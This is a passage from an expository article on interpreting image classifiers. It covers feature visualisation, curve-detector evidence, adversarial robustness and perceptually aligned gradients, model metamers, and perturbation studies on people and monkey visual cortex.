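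Drawn curves and hand-set weights don't depend on an optimised image, so their agreement with one is independent evidence of what the unit detects. If the visualisations had shown only quirks of the search, simple line drawings would be unlikely to activate the unit so strongly. The agreement is also evidence against the claim that feature visualisation never shows how a network processes natural images, at least for these units.

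The evidence from photographs is less clear. Strong activations are rare, and many of the images that activate the unit weakly contain no obvious curve. Curves and imperfect curves account for about 55% of the unit's total activation over all ImageNet images. Cammarata and colleagues attribute the rest to labelling errors and to noisy images that activate the unit by mistake. They found faint curves in many of the unexplained images by using feature visualisation to draw what the unit had responded to, so this part of the evidence is not independent of the method in question.

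Barely perceptible changes in the orientation or curvature of a drawn curve could also change the unit's activation by several standard deviations, and the team suspected that unrestricted changes to the pixels would have even larger effects. "Detects curves" can describe the unit's behaviour on photographs and drawings well and still fail on an adversarial example.

It is hard to know how far this success extends to other units. Curves are easy to draw and appear early in the network, where researchers can follow the weights back to the pixels. The team expected to study the curve family for a week, but it took months. *Zoom In* acknowledges that some of the tests become laborious for more abstract features, although researchers can still use a 3D model to render dogs' heads from many angles. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* uses the same combination of photographs, visualisations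 and drawn curves to study features found by sparse autoencoders.

The disputed cat-and-car unit is a reason to be cautious about less thoroughly tested readings. Olah and colleagues, including Cammarata, wrote in 2020 that it does not respond to anything cats and cars have in common, and that feature visualisation shows it detects eyes and whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts. Cammarata's later reading, that the unit detects a V shape, contradicts this. People can see either several objects or one shape in the same images. To decide between these readings, one would have to show the unit V shapes without cats or cars, and cats and cars without the V.

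### Checks for an optimised image

Geirhos and colleagues recommend using feature visualisation to explore a network and form hypotheses, not to confirm them. They also advise combining it with other methods, such as photographs from the dataset. For someone who has an optimised image and a guess about what the unit detects, the cases above suggest these checks:

1. Make several images, with different starting points, priors and a diversity term, and keep them all. *Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2* (2026) applies the method to a model of brain responses and reports that the image with the highest activation was not clearly the most recognisable. The paper recommends choosing examples by eye. This is reasonable when the answer is already known, but for an unfamiliar unit it favours whatever the researcher expects to see. Agreement between runs is weak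 evidence too, because searches from different random images often end up with similar pictures, as Nguyen and colleagues note. They mention a unit that responds to both human and lion faces, which a single picture might not reveal.

2. Compare the image's activation with those of photographs, then blur the image or remove parts of it and measure again. If the activation collapses while the supposed feature is still clearly visible, something else was causing most of it.

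3. Compare activations in earlier layers, as Geirhos and colleagues did. A hidden unit has no class label, so the comparison could use photographs that activate it strongly. A poor match is a warning, but a good match doesn't prove that the interpretation is right.

4. Look at photographs from the whole range of activations, including weak and negative ones. If possible, have someone label them without seeing the activations or knowing the hypothesis.

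5. Separate the supposed feature from the things that usually accompany it, using drawn, edited or carefully chosen pictures. Accuracy on ordinary photographs is not enough. The linear classifiers that Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues trained for 148 kinds of object were right 81% of the time on average, but the versions trained on the first ones' mistakes, without any examples of the object, still reached 74%.

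6. Attack the unit. Take photographs without the feature and look for small perturbations that activate the unit strongly. If the attack succeeds, the interpretation may still hold for ordinary photographs, but nobody should rely on it when someone could have tampered with the image.

7. Look at which earlier units feed into this one and which later units use its output. If the interpretation is right, these connections should make sense, and changing the relevant weights should change the response in the way it predicts.

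## Are optimised images more meaningful in robust networks?

An image prior keeps static out of the optimised image, but the unit still responds strongly to static. Adversarial training changes the network itself. If a robust network ignores faint patterns, the optimisation has to change the image visibly to raise the activation, and the result may be readable without a prior.

### Recovering a picture from its activations

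To build their filtered training sets, Ilyas and colleagues changed one image to match another's activations in the last hidden layer. The change to the image was visible when they used a robust network but only faint when they used a standard one. *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations* (Engstrom, Tsipras and colleagues, 2019) studied this difference in ResNet-50, with no image prior and at first no limit on how much the image could change.

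With the robust network, the altered image came to look like the target photograph, though not in every detail. The search also worked when started from random noise, and it recovered recognisable versions of objects from classes outside the training set.

When the team limited the size of the change, the standard network's activations still came close to the target. The robust network's activations matched closely only when the limit was much larger than the one used in its training. Even with a small limit, the altered image began to show some obvious features of the target photograph.

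The team then optimised images to maximise the activation of single units in the same layer. In the robust network, each unit produced the same recognisable pattern from different starting images, and the test photographs that activated the unit most also contained the pattern. In the standard network, the result often resembled the starting image or contained abstract shapes. Random shifts and rotations made a standard network's pictures clearer, but still harder to recognise than those from the robust network.

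The match with test photographs is useful evidence because the search didn't create those photographs. But the team judged the pictures by eye, and Zimmermann and colleagues later found that, even for an adversarially trained network, photographs helped people more than visualisations did.

### Drawing with a classifier

In *Image Synthesis with a Single (Robust) Classifier*, Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues (2019) used the same property to generate pictures. For each class, they fitted a bell-shaped distribution to the pixel values of real images, drew a random starting image from it, and used PGD to raise the class's score. They also used the same classifier to fill in missing parts of photographs, sharpen small images and turn sketches into realistic pictures.

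They scored the generated pictures with the Inception Score, which is high when a separate, standard classifier confidently assigns each picture to a class and the pictures cover many classes. On ImageNet, the robust classifier's pictures scored 259, compared with 233 for BigGAN, a leading image generator of the time, and 332 for real photographs. They also used the Fréchet Inception Distance, which compares the activations of generated and real images, with lower values being better. The robust classifier did much worse than BigGAN on this measure, scoring 36.0 against 7.4.

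Santurkar and colleagues explained the difference by noting that their pictures are essentially adversarial examples, which often fool other networks too. This raises the Inception Score without making the pictures more realistic. The starting images also contained some information about the class, such as its typical colours, so not everything in the result came from the classifier.

Optimised images show what the classifier has learned, which may not be what its designers intended. One study trained robust classifiers to tell horses from zebras, then tried to turn one animal into the other by changing the image to raise the other class's score. With classifiers trained against L∞ attacks, this sometimes changed the background instead of the animal.

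### Why the gradients become readable

Geometry explains part of this. If a unit's activation can change by at most K for each unit of L2 distance, raising it by 10 requires changing the image by a distance of at least 10/K. With K = 20, a distance of 0.5 may be enough, which is invisible in a photograph, but with K = 0.5 the distance must be at least 20. Adversarial training directly limits sensitivity only near the training images, but the results with different budgets suggest that the effect extends well beyond them.

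This explains why the change has to be large, but not why it looks like an object, since strong static is also a large change. Engstrom and colleagues argued that adversarial training teaches a network to ignore changes that people ignore, which encourages it to use features that people use.

*Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?* (Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju, 2023) proposed a more specific mechanism. Like the dimpled manifold model, it assumes that natural images lie near a low-dimensional surface. A network needs some sensitivity to changes along this surface to tell the classes apart. Sensitivity to changes that lead off the surface doesn't help it classify ordinary images, so training for robustness can remove that sensitivity with little loss of accuracy.

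A unit with two inputs shows how this works. Suppose the correct output is x₁, the average of x₁² is 1, and x₂ is 0 in every natural image. The unit computes w₁x₁ + w₂x₂. With weights of (1, 3), it is always right on natural images, but its gradient is also (1, 3), so 90% of the gradient's squared length lies in a direction in which natural images never vary. Now add a penalty on the length of the gradient and minimise

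(w₁ − 1)² + λ(w₁² + w₂²).

The best solution has w₂ = 0 and w₁ = 1/(1 + λ). With λ = 0.1, the weights are (0.91, 0), so the unit's output is still nearly right and its gradient lies entirely along the natural direction. With λ = 9, the weights are (0.1, 0), and the unit hardly responds to any input. Adversarial training has a similar effect for small L2 perturbations, because the worst perturbation of length ε raises the loss by about ε times the length of the loss's gradient.

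Srinivas and colleagues found these stages when they trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with increasing pressure to be robust. They estimated the surface of natural images with an autoencoder, then changed images randomly, both along this surface and away from it. At first, the networks were more sensitive to changes away from the surface. More pressure reduced this sensitivity, but sensitivity along the surface stayed roughly constant. Under still more pressure, sensitivity along the surface also fell, and accuracy fell steeply.

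The gradients looked most natural at the intermediate stage. The team measured this by comparing them with the directions in which a diffusion model, a type of image generator, would change an image to make it more probable. Adversarial training, a penalty on the gradient and randomised smoothing all produced a similar pattern, so it does not require attacks during training.

Another experiment added a meaningless letter "A" to images of digits. Relative to its sensitivity to noise on the digit, a robust network was much less sensitive to noise on the letter than a standard network was. This supports the idea that a robust network's gradient highlights what matters for the label, not just anything that looks natural.

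The account is plausible but incomplete. Srinivas and colleagues acknowledge that they have no rigorous explanation for why robust training reduces sensitivity off the surface first. Their measure of how natural a gradient looks also relies on two other networks, the diffusion model and an AlexNet that scores similarity, rather than on people's judgements.

### Similar patterns in standard networks

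Readable images do not require a robust network. *Pulling Back the Curtain on Deep Networks* (Satkiewicz, Corizzo and Pietroń, 2025) obtained them from standard pretrained networks by changing only the calculation that sets the search direction.

In the ordinary gradient calculation, a ReLU acts as a switch that blocks the signal for an input of −0.1 and lets all of it through for an input of +0.1. Satkiewicz and colleagues replaced this switch with a gradual one, based on how often the input would be positive if it varied slightly. If the variation followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.6, an input of −0.1 would let through about 43% of the signal and an input of +0.1 about 57%. They softened max pooling in a similar way. Neither change affects the network's outputs.

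Following these softened directions for ten steps added ostrich-like necks, eyes and beaks to photographs that contained no ostriches. Ordinary gradients mostly produced noise under the same settings. The method worked on ResNet-50, VGG and a vision transformer without using a penalty for unnatural images. For the transformer, it mainly ignored how the image changes the attention weights, instead of softening switches.

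The team also tested how well the directions predict changes in a class's score when the image changes. For ResNet-50, the average error was 5.4 for softened ascent and 29.5 for ordinary gradient ascent. Across 60 comparisons on several measures, the new directions did better in 46, worse in seven and about the same in the rest.

Softening the ReLUs adds no information about ostriches, so the beaks must reflect information in the standard network's weights. Standard networks may therefore already contain some of the readable patterns, and robust training may make them more prominent in the gradient. However, the softened direction is not the network's true gradient, and it leaves out some of the abrupt local behaviour that attackers exploit. The readable pictures are also selected examples, and nobody tested whether people recognise them.

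### Static that matches a photograph

Even when a search finds a recognisable image with the right activations, other images with the same activations may be unrecognisable. In *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) looked for such images and tested them on people.

In the study of colour vision, metamers are physically different lights that look the same to a person. A model metamer is an image that differs from a photograph but produces nearly the same activations in a chosen layer of a network. Feather and colleagues made them as follows:

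1. Record a photograph's activations A in one layer.
2. Start from random noise and change the image by gradient descent to reduce ‖A − A′‖/‖A‖, where A′ is the new image's activations.
3. Keep the image only if its activations match far better than those of randomly paired photographs and the network gives it the same label as the original.
4. Show the image to people for 300 milliseconds and ask them to choose one of 16 categories, such as "bear" or "bicycle".

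Unlike a feature adversary, a metamer does not have to look like another photograph. If a network ignores only the differences that people ignore when they name an object, people should recognise every metamer as the original object. Someone guessing would be right about 6% of the time.

| Layer matched | Standard networks | Adversarially trained networks |
|---|---|---|
| Early | Mostly recognisable, and close to the original photograph | Mostly recognisable |
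| Late | Recognition falls to near chance | Clearly better than for standard networks, but below natural images |

The decline appeared in all ten standard networks in the main tests, including five trained on larger datasets. It also appeared in networks trained without labels and in networks trained to rely less on texture. Many late-layer metamers looked like noise to people, although the networks still classified them as accurately as the original photographs.

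Adversarial training made metamers easier to recognise in every vision network tested, while training on random perturbations of the same size did not give the same benefit. Adding a smoothness prior to the search also made a standard AlexNet's metamers easier to recognise, but less so than adversarial training did. Images made with the prior tended to match the target activations less closely.

Robustness alone does not explain the improvement. Among 25 adversarially trained networks, the correlation between robustness and people's recognition of final-layer metamers was 0.31, which was not statistically significant. This could fit Srinivas and colleagues' account, in which too much robustness makes gradients less natural. But two modified versions of AlexNet were equally robust, and one had much more recognisable metamers in its intermediate layers. That version blurred its activations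 before reducing their resolution, to avoid the distortions that skipping pixels can cause.

A network can be robust without having recognisable metamers. For example, if a unit calculates the average brightness of an image, changing each pixel value by at most 8/255 changes its activation by at most 8/255, so the unit is robust to small perturbations. But shuffling all the pixels of a photograph produces an unrecognisable image with exactly the same activation. Adversarial training tests whether a network responds to small changes that it should ignore, but it does not directly test whether the network ignores large changes that should matter.

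### Features peculiar to one network

Feather and colleagues also tested each network's metamers on the other networks. Metamers from the late layers of a standard ResNet-50 looked like static, and although that network treated them as photographs, the others mostly failed to recognise them. Metamers from adversarially trained networks were easier for other networks to recognise.

Across 219 network layers, people's recognition of the metamers closely followed the average recognition by other networks. This suggests that much of the mismatch between a network and people comes from that network's own quirks, not from something every network must learn for the task. Adversarial training seems to remove some of these quirks. Nakkiran's perturbations fooled one network and almost no others, which also suggests that networks differ in ways that ordinary test accuracy does not show.

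The result limits what we can learn about a standard network from a readable visualisation. If static and a photograph of a bear produce nearly the same activations in a late layer, every unit in later layers receives nearly the same input from both. An optimised image of a bear might strongly activate one of those units, but a visible bear isn't necessary for the activation.

### Changing what people see

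A stronger test of whether robust networks share features with people is to use the networks' gradients to change people's answers. In *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023) altered photographs with PGD, showed each one to people for 200 milliseconds, and asked them to choose one of nine animal categories.

With an L2 budget of 30, changes guided by a robust ResNet-50 led people to choose a category other than the photograph's original one about 90% of the time. When the changes aimed at a particular category, people picked it about 60% of the time, compared with 11% for guessing. Changes guided by a standard network hardly affected people at the same budget. Blending in part of a real photograph from the target category did not work either. The targeted changes also succeeded on photographs from the internet and social media (55%)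 and on images that began as noise (70%).

These figures are much better evidence than selected pictures, because people did not know which category each change was aimed at. The comparison with a standard network also shows that the size of the change alone does not explain the effect. A robust network's gradient evidently contains patterns that people use to recognise animals.

The perturbations were not tiny, however. For a 224-by-224 image, an L2 distance of 30 is equivalent to changing every value by about 20 steps out of 255. The same budget would let an attacker change every value in a 55-by-55-pixel patch by 0.3 on a 0-to-1 scale, which is enough to draw a small object. Gaziv and colleagues called 30 a low budget because random noise of that size does not disrupt people's recognition, and because two ImageNet photographs are typically about 130 apart. But random noise is a poor guide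 to the effect of a chosen change, so the low budget doesn't mean the changes were invisible to people. In this respect they differ from the faint perturbations that slightly bias people's choices.

Image changes typically had to be about twice as large to have the same effect on people as on a second robust network, which Gaziv and colleagues had trained separately.

### Neurons in a monkey's visual cortex

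Small changes to an image may alter the responses of single neurons even if the whole visual system is hard to fool. In *Adversarially trained neural representations may already be as robust as corresponding biological neural representations*, Guo, Lee and colleagues (2022) used such changes to attack 21 recording sites in a monkey's inferior temporal cortex, a late stage of visual processing that helps recognise objects. Each site recorded several neurons.

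Nobody can calculate a neuron's gradient directly, so the team trained a network to predict the sites' responses and altered images to attack that network instead. They showed the altered images to the monkey, used its responses to improve the network, and repeated the process over six days. They measured sensitivity as the largest change in response for a given limit on the change to the image, divided by the standard deviation of responses to ordinary images.

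Units in the last hidden layer of a standard ResNet-50 were about ten times as sensitive to small image changes as the recording sites, but units in two adversarially trained networks were slightly less sensitive than the sites. The difference between the sites and the adversarially trained networks may be larger than measured, because the attack on the monkey's neurons relied on an approximate model of them, and a better attack could have changed their responses more.

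The team also started with photographs from the category that activated each site least. Perturbations with an average L2 norm of about 4, less than that of turning six black pixels white, raised the response to the level of the site's favourite category. At a norm of 10, the average response was 310 spikes per second, compared with 216 for the favourite categories. But the altered pictures usually did not look like those categories.

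A high response can therefore be a poor guide to what a biological neuron usually detects, as it can for a unit in a network. Similar sensitivity also does not show that robust networks and brains use the same features. Guo and colleagues suggested that other neurons might correct an individual neuron's errors, or that monkeys' perception might be less robust than people assume. They measured single sites and could not tell which explanation was right.

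### Which network the picture describes

Robust training builds a preference for visible features into the network itself, so the search for an optimised image doesn't need an image prior. If an image optimised this way for one of the network's units shows stripes, the stripes are good evidence about that network, as Engstrom and colleagues argued.

Images optimised in a robust network are not evidence about the standard network it replaces. The two networks are trained separately and have different weights, so a unit in one may have no counterpart in the other. Adversarial training also changes many of the things that someone studying the standard network would want to understand. It discourages the use of fragile patterns, seems to reduce superposition, and usually lowers accuracy. The robust classifier that Santurkar and colleagues used to produce their ImageNet pictures was right only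 45% of the time.

Suppose a hospital uses a standard network that identifies a disease partly from a faint pattern left by one type of scanner. Researchers train a robust network on the same scans, and its visualisation shows the clear outline of a tumour. The picture may accurately describe the robust network, but it would give false reassurance about the hospital's network. The scanner pattern is missing from the picture because robust training made the new network insensitive to it.

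Researchers can test whether the robust network's picture also produces a strong response in the standard network. The high Inception Scores show that such pictures often make a standard classifier confident. A strong response would be evidence that the standard network can use the visible pattern, but not that it relies on the pattern for ordinary photographs. To test that, researchers would have to remove the pattern from photographs and measure how the standard network's response changes.
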